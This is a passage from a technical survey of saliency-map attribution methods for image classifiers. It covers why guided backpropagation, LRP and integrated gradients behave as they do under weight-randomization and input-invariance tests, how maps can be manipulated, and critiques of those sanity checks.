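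DeepLIFT also tracks positive and negative relevance separately, but lets each affect the other. For example, negative relevance that passes back through a negative weight counts as positive. When Sixt and colleagues removed this exchange, DeepLIFT converged too. The experiment supports their explanation well because it changes only the step that matters in their theory.

Converged maps also barely differ between classes. On VGG16, the LRP-α1β0 maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on the same photograph were practically identical. Across the test images, the SSIM between maps for the correct class and a randomly chosen class was very close to 1 for converging methods, compared with 0.4 to 0.8 for other methods. Sixt and colleagues suggest that few people noticed because most pictures in the standard datasets contain only one kind of object.

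Some researchers tried to fix this by using the original LRP rule in the fully connected layers and a positive or mostly positive rule in the convolutional ones. On VGG16, randomizing the weights then changed the maps, but mainly in how bright each region was, while the detail within each region stayed the same. A method's maps can therefore change visibly in the randomization test even though the network's upper layers do not affect their fine structure.

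The problem persists in newer networks. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) repeats the cascading randomization on ViT-B/16, a transformer image classifier. With all the weights random, a version of LRP-α2β1 adapted to transformers still gave maps with an absolute Spearman correlation of 0.454 with the originals, the highest of any method compared. The paper also treats the backward pass as a distribution over paths through the network and measures how far randomization shifts it. Randomizing the first layer was enough to shift the distribution almost as far as possible. The relevance therefore takes different routes through the trained and randomized networks, but adding it up at each pixel hides much of the difference. This would happen if many routes lead to similar totals, as in the two-unit example.

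### The input multiplier

IG and gradient times input don't discard negative signals, so neither of the explanations above applies to them. A linear model f(x) = w·x shows what the input multiplier does to their maps. Its gradient is w everywhere, including at every point on the path from the baseline x′ to the input, so:

IG: Eᵢ(x) = wᵢ × (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)

If the weights are random, the plain gradient is noise, but integrated gradients with a black baseline produces the photograph multiplied by noise. Bright areas therefore get large scores of either sign, and black areas get zero.

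Adebayo and colleagues give the same example but mistakenly print wᵢ/2 instead of wᵢ, because their working has an extra α inside the integral. That breaks completeness. With weights (2, 1), input (3, 4) and baseline (0, 0), the output is 10 and the correct IG scores are 6 and 4, but the printed formula gives 3 and 2, which add up to half of the output. The error doesn't affect their comparison of maps, because rescaling the maps removes any constant factor.

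Adebayo and colleagues also tested the effect of multiplying by the input without using a network. They took ImageNet photographs, multiplied each one separately by two unrelated sets of random numbers, and compared the two products. The photograph dominated the result, and the products stayed similar even when the random numbers changed drastically. They suggested that methods that multiply the gradient by the input could be returning mostly the input whenever the gradient looks like noise.

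Suppose one in five pixels in a drawing is white, with value 1, and the rest are black, with value 0. If the drawing is multiplied by two independent sets of standard normal numbers, the expected correlation between the two products is zero, but the ordinary correlation between their magnitudes is about 0.58. The magnitudes correlate because both products are zero in the same four-fifths of the picture. The 2018 results for IG showed the same contrast. A high correlation between magnitudes therefore reveals little about the network when the picture has a black background.

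The raw scores in an IG map can change with the network's weights even when the map looks the same. Sundararajan and Taly randomized a digit classifier layer by layer and printed the sum of the raw scores under each IG map. By completeness, that sum approximates the difference between the network's logits for the digit and for a black image, whether the weights are learned or random. Completeness depends on the multiplier, so removing it would turn IG into an average gradient, which measures something different. A later section discusses whether the multiplier has a similar effect on text.

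### A random filter can outline edges

The plain gradient does not multiply by the input or discard anything, but it can also resemble an edge detector in a very simple network. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network that slides one random 3 by 3 filter over a grey image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. Each pixel falls under the filter at nine positions, once under each weight, so its gradient is the sum of the weights at the positions where the ReLU is on. The pixel's brightness affects this sum only by helping to determine which of those ReLUs are on.

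In a uniform area, all nine ReLUs are in the same state, so all the pixels there get the same slope. Near an edge, some can be on and others off, and the slope changes. A row of pixels is enough to show this. Take a filter with weights 5 and −4 that covers two neighbouring pixels at a time, and a long row that changes from brightness 1 to brightness 5:

Pixels: … 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5 …

Slopes: … 1, 1, −4, 5, 1, 1 …

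Within each flat stretch, the filter's output is positive and every pixel gets the slope 5 − 4 = 1. Where the filter straddles the edge, its output is 5 × 1 − 4 × 5 = −15, so the ReLU is off and the two pixels beside the edge each lose one of the two terms in their slope. The map therefore marks the edge, even though the weights were chosen arbitrarily. It would not mark an edge from 5 to 1, because the filter's output there is positive and the ReLU stays on.

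This does not contradict the proof by Nie and colleagues that the plain gradient of a random network is noise, because the two networks have different last layers. Nie and colleagues gave theirs random weights of both signs, which make the contributions of many filters cancel. In the single-filter network, the last layer adds up the outputs, so every signal coming back is positive. Guided backpropagation then has nothing extra to discard and gives the same map as the gradient.

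Adebayo and colleagues suggest only that something similar may happen in networks with many convolutional layers. In an earlier workshop paper, they conjectured that low-level features dominate the maps and that the architecture strongly shapes those features even before training. The single-filter example makes this plausible but doesn't show how much it matters in a deep network. Nie and colleagues found that the plain gradient of VGG16 with random weights still looked like noise, so this mechanism alone can't explain the sharp outlines that guided backpropagation produces in the same network.

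### A common explanation for the modified rules

The proofs by Nie and colleagues and by Sixt and colleagues cover different methods, even though the maps of guided backpropagation and LRP-α1β0 look much alike. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (Zheng, Sang and Xu, 2025) proposes a single explanation for guided backpropagation, RectGrad, LRP-α1β0 and Deep Taylor decomposition. All four discard terms in the ordinary backward pass that would have pulled the result away from the activations of the layer below. Zheng and colleagues call this a negative filtering rule and measure its effect by alignment, the cosine similarity between the map and the input image.

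Zheng and colleagues' first theorem extends the image-recovery result to all of these rules. For a network with one hidden layer and enough random filters, the map is again approximately the image. Nie and colleagues had assumed normally distributed weights, but this theorem requires only that the weights have an average of zero and favour no direction. Active filters point towards the input, and negative backward signals would reverse some of them. The rules discard those signals, so all the remaining filters point towards the input, and they average out to it if they are spread evenly.

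A second theorem shows that if the signal arriving at a layer already resembles that layer's activations, the signal it passes down is closer to the layer's input than if the arriving signal were arbitrary. Alignment at one layer therefore improves alignment at the next, down to the pixels. Random weights also produce alignment, so randomizing the upper layers doesn't interrupt this process, and the map changes little. The theorem requires filters of equal length at right angles to one another. Random filters in high dimensions nearly satisfy this, but the learned filters of VGG16 fit it less well, and alignment was also weaker in the trained network.

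Zheng and colleagues tested their account against three earlier ones. On VGG16, weights drawn evenly from a ring, which favour no direction but aren't normally distributed, gave about as much alignment as normally distributed weights. Drawing each entry separately and evenly from −1 to 1 gave clearly less alignment and distorted the colours. This supports the milder assumption that the weights favour no direction, whether or not they are normally distributed. It doesn't contradict Nie and colleagues, whose theorem covers only normally distributed weights.

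Zheng and colleagues dispute the rank-1 argument, pointing out that guided backpropagation and RectGrad fail in the same way without multiplying non-negative matrices. They also set most of the weights in the upper layers to zero instead of randomizing them. In the fully connected layer, for example, they kept only 0.25% of the input units. The maps then lost much of their content, which shouldn't happen if the upper layers can only rescale them. This shows that the maps are insensitive to random weights, but not to every change in the weights. The result is weaker as an objection to the theorem, because Sixt and colleagues exclude matrices whose columns are zero or at right angles to each other, and removing almost all the weights pushes a layer towards those cases.

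The third comparison tested a 2023 suggestion by Binder, Weber and colleagues that the maps survive because randomization preserves the influence of the largest activations. Zheng and colleagues passed relevance back from only the largest 10% of a layer's activations, and then from the smallest 10% of those above zero. The two maps differed noticeably when relevance was passed back from lower layers but were practically the same when it was passed back from higher layers, so large activations can't be the whole reason the maps survive.

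The alignment account doesn't cover IG, which keeps the negative terms, so the input multiplier remains the explanation for IG. For the methods it does cover, Zheng and colleagues propose reading the map as a picture of the information the network uses rather than as a set of scores for the pixels. In a trained VGG16, the map of a bird loses the leaves and branches but keeps the bird's edges. They also fed guided backpropagation maps back into a small classifier, ResNet-18, as if they were photographs. The classifier was more often right about the original image when it made a similar decision from the map alone, which suggests that the maps contain information the network can use.

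## Can an explanation change when the model's behaviour does not?

In the randomization tests, researchers change what a network has learned and check whether the map changes too. They can also do the reverse, keeping the network's behaviour fixed and checking whether the map changes. Two groups published tests of this second kind in autumn 2017, about a year before Adebayo and colleagues' paper. One group changed how images are encoded and adjusted the network to compensate, while the other altered the images by amounts too small to see. In both cases, many maps changed although the network's answers did not. Researchers have since argued about whether the problem lies in the methods, the way people use them, or the networks.

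### Shifting the input and the bias

A grey picture can be encoded with pixel values from 0 for black to 1 for white, or from −1 for black to 0 for white, and the choice is arbitrary. In *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) argue that if a change of encoding doesn't affect the model's behaviour, it shouldn't affect the attribution either. They call this requirement input invariance.

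Their test adds the same vector m to every input and then cancels it inside the network. A unit in the first layer with weights w and bias b₁, the constant it adds, computes w·x + b₁ before its ReLU. After the shift, the same unit with a new bias b₂ computes w·(x + m) + b₂. The two totals are equal if:

b₂ = b₁ − w·m

Nothing else in the network changes, so the two networks have the same output and gradient for every picture. A single linear unit with w = (2, 1), b₁ = 0, x = (1, 0) and m = (−1, −1) shows what happens to the attributions. Here w·m is −3, so b₂ is 3.

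| | Original network | Shifted network |
|---|---|---|
| Input | (1, 0) | (0, −1) |
| Bias | 0 | 3 |
| Output | 2 | 2 |
| Gradient | (2, 1) | (2, 1) |
| Gradient times input | (2, 0) | (0, −1) |

Gradient times input assigns all of the attribution to x₁ in the original network, but in the shifted network it assigns zero to x₁ and a negative score to x₂.

Kindermans and colleagues ran the test on MNIST digits, using a network with three layers of 1,024 ReLU units. They shifted the pixel values from the range 0 to 1 to the range −1 to 0. Both networks had an accuracy of 98.3%. The maps compared as follows:

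- The gradient, guided backpropagation and PatternNet, which looks for the input patterns that activate a network's units, gave identical maps for both networks.
- Gradient times input gave different maps.
- IG gave identical maps with a black image as the baseline, but different maps with a baseline of all zeros.
- Deep Taylor decomposition gave different maps with a zero reference point, which makes it equivalent to LRP. It gave identical maps with the reference point from PatternAttribution, which depends on how the data vary and so isn't affected by a constant shift.
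- SmoothGrad behaved like whichever method it was averaging.

The two IG results differ because zero means black in one encoding and white in the other. A black image has the value 0 before the shift and −1 after it, so the difference between the input and a black baseline stays the same. In the linear example, a baseline of (−1, −1) in the shifted network gives (2, 0), as in the original network.

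The gradient passes only because the shift doesn't change the weights. If the new encoding instead doubled x₁ and the network halved the weight on x₁ to compensate, the input would be (2, 0) and the output would still be 2. The gradient would change from (2, 1) to (1, 1), while gradient times input would stay at (2, 0). Kindermans and colleagues acknowledge that the gradient can differ between networks with different weights, even if their predictions are the same.

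### Planting a picture in the map

The shift can also vary from pixel to pixel. When Kindermans and colleagues used an image of a checkered box as m, the boxes appeared in the maps from gradient times input, LRP and IG. Even the black baseline failed this time. It sets every pixel to the lowest value in the dataset, so subtracting it doesn't remove a pattern that varies across the image.

They then worked backward from a map they wanted. To give the pixels of one particular image x the scores s under gradient times input, (x + m) times the gradient must equal s, so for each pixel:

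m = s / (∂S/∂x) − x

In the linear example, someone who wants the scores (0, 5) can use m = (−1, 5). The input becomes (0, 5), the new bias is −3, and the output is still 2. Kindermans and colleagues used a hand-drawn cat for s and limited the shift to 0.3 in either direction so that the digit stayed visible. The cat appeared in the maps from gradient times input, LRP and IG with either baseline, but not in the PatternAttribution map. A person would notice a cat in the explanation of a digit, but Kindermans and colleagues worry more about audio and language models, where a planted pattern would be harder to recognise.

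Guided backpropagation passes the input invariance test although it fails the randomization test. Its map depends on the weights and on which ReLUs are active, and both are the same in the two networks. A program that returned one fixed picture for every network would also pass. The test can therefore detect attributions that depend on something irrelevant, but it can't show that they depend on anything the network learned.

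### Should the baseline move with the data?

A baseline is an input, so a change of encoding should apply to it too. If the input becomes x + m and the baseline becomes x′ + m, the difference between them is still x − x′. Each point on the path between them also shifts by m, so it encodes the same picture as before, and IG gives the same scores. In the cat experiment, using the black image plus m as the baseline removes the cat from the map.

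*Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (2011) had already proved a more general version of this. Under a family of path methods, including the cost-sharing method behind IG, attributions stay the same when the input and baseline are shifted and rescaled and the function is adjusted to match. This property is called affine scale invariance. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) gives the example of a model that uses temperature. Switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit shouldn't change the score that temperature receives. With IG the score stays the same if the baseline is converted too, but the gradient changes with the unit.

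This answers the failures of IG on MNIST well, since the experiment fixed the baseline's numerical values or its uniform shade instead of its meaning. It doesn't help with gradient times input, which has no baseline to move. It also assumes that the user knows which input stands for "no information", and Kindermans and colleagues' broader complaint was that IG leaves this choice open. They suggested normalising the data before computing attributions. Subtracting the average image from every input, for example, would cancel any constant shift, but they pointed out that normalisation can't handle every possible transformation.

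Later work has not found a rule for choosing the baseline. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* treats it as a setting the user has to pick, compares several ways of representing missing information in images, and concludes that it is still difficult to measure which is best. Apollo Research's *Interpretability* recommends IG for measuring how strongly features in neighbouring layers interact, and considers zero and the dataset average as baselines. With the average, attributions often don't add up from one layer to the next, because a layer's average activation often differs from what the layer would compute from the average of the layer below. Apollo Research says it has no principled way to choose a baseline. All-zero baselines are also common for text, as a later section explains.

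Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, argue that some of these failures may be unavoidable. A ReLU network is linear within each small region of its input space. One might want a saliency map to stay the same throughout such a region, as the gradient does, and also to contain enough information, together with the input, to recover the output. Srinivas and Fleuret proved that no saliency map can do both in general, because a map of D inputs has only D values, while a linear function of those inputs has D weights and a bias.

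Integrated gradients (IG) attributions add up to the change in output from the baseline, but they can vary within a region where the model is linear. Srinivas and Fleuret give the example of a function that equals x₁ + 3x₂ when both inputs are at most 1, and 3x₁ + x₂ when both are above 1. With a zero baseline, IG gives (2.5, 3.5) at the point (1.5, 1.5) and (10, 6) at the point (4, 4). The slopes are (3, 1) at both points, but x₂ appears more important at the first and x₁ at the second.

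Srinivas and Fleuret's remedy is to attribute part of the output to the biases. A ReLU network's output equals the sum of each input times its gradient, plus the sum of each bias times its gradient. In the linear example, the inputs contribute 2 and the bias 0 in the original network, while the inputs contribute −1 and the bias 3 in the shifted network. The shift moved 3 units from the inputs to the bias. This explains the discrepancy, but the two networks still have different attributions for the same output. Srinivas and Fleuret also developed a version for images, called FullGrad. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) notes that in practice FullGrad leaves out the biases of the fully connected layers, so the theoretical guarantee no longer holds exactly.

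The gradient, by contrast, can stay the same when the model's output changes. If the bias in the linear example rises from 0 to 3 while the input stays at (1, 0), the output rises from 2 to 5 but the gradient doesn't change. Srinivas and Fleuret point out that gradient maps and guided backpropagation therefore fail a randomization test that changes only the bias of the last layer.

### Changing the map through the image

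In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) kept the network fixed and searched for a small change to the image that would alter the saliency map as much as possible without changing the predicted class. The search took 300 small steps and could change no pixel value by more than a fixed limit. One version of the attack lowered the scores of the highest-ranked pixels, another moved the map's centre of mass, and a third concentrated the scores in a chosen region. The search depends on how the gradient changes, but the gradient of a ReLU network is constant within each linear region. They therefore replaced the ReLUs with a smooth approximation during the search, then tested the final image on the original network.

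Ghorbani and colleagues attacked the gradient, IG and DeepLIFT using 512 ImageNet photographs that SqueezeNet, a small convolutional classifier, had classified correctly. As a comparison, they added random noise that moved every pixel value up or down by 8, on a scale that usually runs from 0 to 255. For all three methods, the 1,000 highest-scored pixels before and after the noise overlapped by less than 30% on average. This low overlap exaggerates how different the maps look, because the noise left their overall shape mostly intact. The deliberate attacks changed the maps much more. In a photograph of a trailer truck, for example, an attack moved the highlighted area to a cloud above the truck, and the network still recognised the truck. IG was the hardest method to attack, but its maps also changed.

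Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, showed that an attacker can choose the entire map. With h for the map, g for the network's outputs, t for the target map and γ for a weighting factor, they looked for an altered image z that makes the following quantity small:

‖h(z) − t‖² + γ ‖g(z) − g(x)‖²

The second term keeps the outputs for all classes, not just the predicted one, close to their original values. Dombrowski and colleagues tested the attack on VGG16 with 100 images for each of six methods: the gradient, gradient times input, IG, guided backpropagation, LRP with a positive rule, and PatternAttribution. The target was usually the map of another photograph, so a picture of a dog might receive the explanation of a picture of a cat. One target map was a line of text with the message that the explanation had been manipulated.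 The predicted class never changed, and the outputs typically moved by about 0.001. The attack also worked on three other networks. However, an attacker needs access to the network's weights to run this kind of search.

Guided backpropagation produced the map of a cat from an altered photograph that still looked like a dog. This is surprising because its map partly reconstructs the image, and it shows that the method doesn't only copy what a person can see. In the panda experiment by Nie and colleagues, the map stayed almost the same, but they designed that perturbation to fool the classifier, not to change the map.

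### Why small changes can turn the gradient

Even the function max(x₁, x₂), which equals x₁ + ReLU(x₂ − x₁), reproduces the effect. At (1, 0.99) its output is 1 and its gradient is (1, 0). At (0.99, 1) the output is still 1, but the gradient is (0, 1). Each input has changed by only 0.01, yet all the attribution has moved from x₁ to x₂. Gradient times input and IG with a zero baseline give the same attributions as the gradient at both points.

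The points where this function equals 1 form a line with a right-angled corner at (1, 1). The gradient is perpendicular to this line, so its direction changes sharply at the corner. In a real network, the images with the same output form a surface in a space with thousands of dimensions, and the ReLUs give that surface many kinks. An attacker can move an image along the surface until the gradient points in a different direction, without changing the output.

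Dombrowski and colleagues made this precise for networks that use a smooth substitute for ReLU:

softplus(z) = (1/β) log(1 + e^(βz))

The larger β is, the closer softplus comes to ReLU and the sharper the bends. They proved that, between two nearby points on the surface, the gradient scaled to length 1 can change by at most βC times the distance between them along the surface, where C is a constant that depends on the network's weights. The theorem covers only the gradient, but the experiments suggest that something similar holds for the other methods.

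Ghorbani and colleagues gave a similar explanation using the matrix H of second derivatives, since a small perturbation δ changes the gradient by about Hδ. They added that the number of pixels matters. For a single unit with weights w, an attacker who moves every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes the unit's total by ε times the sum of the weights' magnitudes. If w has length 1 and d equal entries, that sum is √d, which is about 55 for a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels and about 388 for one of 224 by 224. This agrees with their finding that maps for the small CIFAR-10 images were harder to attack. The effect on a single unit isn't the whole explanation, though, because all its scores change by the same factor and the rescaled map looks the same. The pattern changes only when several units interact, as in the max example.

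If kinks are the problem, smoothing should help. Dombrowski and colleagues replaced every ReLU in a copy of the network with softplus, using β around 1. Maps computed from this copy recovered the original maps from manipulated images and were also harder to attack directly. In the max example with β = 1, both points get scores of about (0.5, 0.5). SmoothGrad has a similar effect, and they proved that the two kinds of smoothing are equivalent for a network with one layer.

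However, a smoothed map describes a different function from the one that made the prediction. Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, put smooth activations into a trained ResNet-50. The maps became almost perfectly stable, but accuracy on photographs of ten classes fell from 77% to 10%, which is no better than guessing. Dombrowski and colleagues continued to use the original network for predictions, so their method does not reduce accuracy, but the map may come from a smoothed copy that no longer recognises the object.

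### A fragile map or a fragile network?

In the max example both gradients are correct, because the function responds to different inputs at the two points. Ghorbani and colleagues likewise say that in their attacks the gradient accurately measures the network's sensitivity at each image, and that the network itself is fragile. *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors* (2018) attributes the failures in both 2017 papers to a lack of model robustness and concludes that better interpretation methods won't be enough without better models. That is plausible for the attacks on images. It doesn't fit the experiment by Kindermans and colleagues, in which the two networks behave identically, because making both networks more robust would not make their gradient times input maps agree.

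Training experiments partly support the idea that unstable maps come from the network. *Attributional Robustness Training using Input-Gradient Spatial Alignment* (2019) trained networks to have stable maps and found that their predictions also became about as resistant to attack as those of networks given adversarial training, which uses deliberately perturbed images. But resistant predictions don't guarantee stable maps. *Enhanced Regularizers for Attributional Robustness* (2020) shows successful attacks on the maps of adversarially trained networks. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) finds that adversarial training makes maps sparser and steadier under random noise, but can also make them fluctuate more when the logits barely change.

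Mehrpanah and colleagues found that an ordinary training setting can protect gradient maps from manipulation as much as a special defence. They measured the largest change an attacker could make to the direction of the gradient map, on a scale from 0 to about 2. With a larger learning rate, which means bigger weight updates, the average of this measure for ResNet-50 fell from 0.61 to 0.10, and accuracy rose from 77% to 83%. Penalising curvature directly gave similar results but took about four times as long to train. The attribution method and the architecture were the same throughout, so the difference must come from the trained weights. The improvement often didn't extend to maps based on attention, the weights with which a transformer combines parts of its input.

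If the network affects stability this much, a stability test can't easily compare attribution methods. Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, trained a good and a bad network on each of three image datasets and ranked the methods by an existing measure of stability. On CIFAR-10, IG came last for the network with 83.9% accuracy but fourth for the one with 56.9%. They propose comparing maps only between similar images for which the network gives similar logits. By this measure, the methods ranked in the same order for good and bad networks. Their experiments used a loose definition of similar logits, allowing them to differ by as much as 5.

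Kiourti and colleagues also found that SmoothGrad was the second most stable method but had the lowest fidelity. They measured fidelity by checking whether removing higher-scored pixels changes the output more. IG and gradient times input were less stable but had higher fidelity. A method can gain stability by averaging away details that the network uses, so the most stable map isn't necessarily the best one.

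Someone who controls the model can change its saliency maps without changing the images. Real images fill only a thin part of the space of possible pixel values, and *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) shows that a model's outputs on that part don't determine its gradient in directions that lead away from it. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are equal in every real input. Then x₁ + x₂ and 101x₁ − 99x₂ agree on all real data, but their gradients are (1, 1) and (101, −99). A developer could use this to hide a model's reliance on a sensitive feature. Researchers have manipulated the gradients of text models in a similar way, as a later section describes.

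*Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) adds random noise to the input image many times and uses the results to certify individual pixels of the map against any perturbation up to a certain size. The certificate covers only stability, and *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (2026) warns that a very stable map can still point to a misleading part of the image.

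## Are the randomization tests themselves sound?

Critics of the 2018 tests mostly accept their premise that a map should change when the network loses what it learned. They object to how Adebayo and colleagues measured the change, which tasks they used and which layers they randomized first. These objections largely rebut the claim that integrated gradients (IG) ignores the weights, but they are a much weaker defense of guided backpropagation and the positive-only versions of LRP.

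### Black pixels and missing signs

In June 2018, Sundararajan and Taly, two of the three inventors of IG, replied to the workshop paper, which had found a rank correlation of nearly 1 between IG maps from trained and randomized digit classifiers. They attributed the high correlation to the maps' missing signs and to black pixels, which IG always scores as zero.

Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical MNIST picture are black. They tie for last place in both rankings, and the correlation counts the ties as agreement. Suppose a fraction p of the pixels scores zero in both maps, while the remaining scores are positive and unrelated. The expected rank correlation is then:

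Rank correlation ≈ 3p / (3p + (1 − p)²)

The correlation is 0.86 if half the pixels are black and 0.98 if 80% are. Similarly, in a simulation by Sundararajan and Taly, two random vectors the size of an MNIST picture had a correlation above 0.8 when the same half of their entries were zero. A correlation near 1 is therefore not evidence of what the two networks learned.

Sundararajan and Taly then compared the maps of 50 digits without the black pixels. The absolute correlation dropped sharply as soon as the output layer was randomized, and levelled off at about 0.4. As a baseline, they multiplied digits by unrelated random vectors and compared the products in the same way, which gave an average correlation of 0.424. The resemblance left in the IG maps is therefore about what the input multiplier produces alone. When they kept the signs, the correlation fell to 0 even with the black pixels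 included.

They also plotted positive and negative scores separately. Whole strokes of a digit stood out in the trained network, but in the randomized networks the highlighted pieces were disconnected, and parts of an 8 switched from positive to negative.

This reply addresses the numerical results better than the visual ones, and Sundararajan and Taly agree that researchers need to study how viewers read such maps. They tested only IG on MNIST, although the signed results for Inception v3 in the longer 2018 paper are consistent with theirs. They claim only that the workshop paper hadn't shown IG to be untrustworthy. Their argument doesn't apply to guided backpropagation, which has no input multiplier.

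### Does the choice of task decide the result?

A saliency method could produce similar maps for a trained network and a random one even if it describes both accurately. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) argues this for MNIST, where the digit is the only object in each picture. A correct map for a trained classifier highlights the digit, but a correct map for a random network might highlight it too, since nothing else in the picture can affect the output much. The paper suggests that the same argument may apply to ImageNet, where most photographs show one centred object.

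They express the argument in the language of causal inference. The task determines both what the trained network learns and which images the researchers test it on, so Yona and Greenfeld call it a confounder. They propose averaging the change in the map over several tasks t:

Effect at image x = Σₜ Pr(t | x) × (map from the network trained on t − map from the random network)

"Confounder" is a slightly misleading word here, because the researchers hold the image fixed and replace the weights, so they measure the effect of the weights for the task they chose. But that effect can differ from task to task, and finding none on one task doesn't show that a method ignores the weights in general.

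Yona and Greenfeld built tasks in which a trained network should use only part of the picture. In the first task, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to tell the cut digits from the whole ones. Guided backpropagation's map of a whole digit was clearly different for this network than for a random one, which isn't the case for an ordinary digit classifier.

For the second task, they added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit. They trained one network to identify the addition and another to identify the digit, and both reached 99% accuracy. The guided backpropagation maps highlighted the added shape for the first network and the digit for the second. The third task used pairs of small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and a ResNet-18 learned to name only the espresso, with about 77% accuracy. After this training, the network's maps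 marked the espresso. Before it, they marked both objects, as did the maps from a random network. The plain gradient also passed the second and third tasks.

These results refute the claim that guided backpropagation maps never depend on what a network has learned, but they don't show that the maps depend on the upper layers. The networks in each comparison also differed in their lower layers, which do affect guided backpropagation, so the finding by Sixt and colleagues that randomizing the last layer leaves the maps unchanged still stands. The tasks also never compared one network's maps for two different classes in the same picture, as in the cat and dog example where guided backpropagation had done badly. The evidence consists of example maps, without similarity scores.

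Yona and Greenfeld agree that nobody should debug a network with a method whose output doesn't depend on that network, but they object that this requirement may be too weak to be useful. If guided backpropagation and the gradient both pass on suitable tasks, the test gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

### Why noise gets the best score

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, began by showing that two kinds of test rank attribution methods differently. Most of them had helped develop LRP, so they had a stake in the result. Using 1,000 ImageNet photographs and three classifiers, they blurred the 30 highest-scored patches of each photograph one by one and measured how far the class probability fell. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did substantially better on this test than the gradient, gradient times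 input and IG. In the randomization test, guided backpropagation had done worse than all three.

*Hidden Monotonicity* has a similar result for VGG16, with removed pixels replaced by the image's mean colour instead of a blur. It measures the total drop in the logit as the first 20% of the pixels are removed. The drop was 2.30 for guided backpropagation, 1.85 for IG and 1.59 for random scores, although the guided backpropagation map came from a layer chosen because it did well on other images. Neither comparison includes an edge detector, so some of this success might come from marking edges that any classifier would need.

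Binder and colleagues blame part of the conflict on the similarity measures. For matching patches of two maps A and B, SSIM includes this factor:

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

Here σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the scores in the two patches, σ_AB is their covariance, and C is a small constant. If the covariance can't be negative, the factor is smallest when the covariance is zero. With both variances at 1 and C at 0.01, the factor is 1 for identical patches and about 0.005 for unrelated ones. Binder and colleagues proved that unrelated noise therefore gets the best possible score on average. They proved similar results for rank correlation and mean squared difference.

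The problem also affects maps that are only partly noise. Suppose two methods return the same outline of the image for every network, with a variance of 1, but the second also adds noise with a variance of 4 that differs for each network. The first method's maps of the trained and random networks have a correlation of 1, while the second's have a correlation of 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2. The second method appears far more sensitive to the weights, even though its outline is just as uninformative.

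The gradients of deep ReLU networks resemble noise, and Binder and colleagues suspect that this is why gradient methods do so well. They divided each map by the square root of its average squared score. With this scaling, the mean squared difference between two unrelated maps is 2 if their scores average zero, and the gradient and IG came close to 2. But a method that followed the weights perfectly could also give unrelated maps for a trained and a random network. The theorem shows that the similarity score can't distinguish such a method from one that produces noise, but it doesn't show that the gradient is only noise.

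The same step replaces the 2018 practice of scaling each map by its extreme values. With that scaling, one unusually large score can shrink all the others, which makes comparisons between methods less reliable.

### What survives when the upper layers are random

The other part of the explanation is that the network's lower layers keep their learned weights until late in the cascade. If φ(x) is the output of those layers and g is the function computed by the random layers above them, the network computes g(φ(x)). When φ doesn't depend on a pixel, neither does the network's output, whatever g is. A faithful map must give that pixel a score of zero both before and after randomization, so the two maps agree there.

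Binder and colleagues kept the learned weights of VGG-16 up to layer 12 and randomized the rest. The LRP maps still assigned little importance to the surface of a lake, a person's skin and grass, while the outline of a fish and a golf flagstick still stood out. A map of the activations at layer 12 already showed much of this pattern.

Strong activations also tend to keep their influence. Suppose two groups of activations feed into a unit with random weights, and every activation in the first group is at least K times as large as any in the second. If the first group's total contribution is positive, the probability that the second group's total exceeds it is at most:

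½ − (1/π) arctan(K/γ), where γ = √(size of the second group / size of the first group)

For groups of equal size and K = 10, this is about 3%. The same regions of the image are therefore likely to dominate the map before and after randomization. Zheng and colleagues later found that large activations can't fully explain why maps stay similar after randomization. Random weights are also negative as often as positive, so a region can stay prominent while its sign changes. Binder and colleagues say the problem is worst for absolute scores. Like Sundararajan and Taly, they want researchers to keep the signs.

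In a ResNet, a skip connection adds the input of a block of layers to the block's output. Randomizing a layer inside the block leaves this added input intact. When Binder and colleagues randomized one convolutional layer near the top of ResNet-34, the 1,000 logits still correlated clearly with the original ones, and the LRP map barely changed. A faithful map should stay much the same if the network does.

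This is a good objection to randomizing one inner layer at a time, but not to the cascade, because the cascade's first step already reduces the network's accuracy to chance. Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) confirmed this in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, where the accuracy of VGG-16 and ResNet-18 fell to about 0.1% after that step.

Binder and colleagues explain why a faithful map may keep some of its structure after randomization, but not how much it should keep. Their argument also doesn't justify LRP-α1β0 giving practically the same map for a cat and a spaniel, because the network in that comparison had all its learned weights. They still accept the test as a yes-or-no check of whether randomization affects a map, but reject using it to rank methods that pass. They also doubt its practical relevance, since nobody would deploy a half-random network. They acknowledge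 that their own occlusion test has a similar weakness, since it relies on partly blurred photographs unlike ordinary ones.

They suggest comparing maps only at pixels that the lower layers respond to, and leaving out whatever passes through skip connections. Both changes would need adjusting for each architecture, while the original test works on any network.

### Smooth and Efficient MPRT

Hedström and colleagues, who include two of Binder's co-authors, tried to repair the parameter randomization test, which they abbreviate as MPRT. Their first version, Smooth MPRT, averages away some of the noise before comparing the maps:

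Smooth MPRT: ρ( (1/N) Σᵢ E(x + gᵢ), (1/N) Σᵢ Ê(x + gᵢ) )

E is the map from the trained network, Ê is the map from the randomized one, each gᵢ is random noise added to the image, and ρ is a similarity measure, here SSIM. Using more than 50 noisy copies made little difference.

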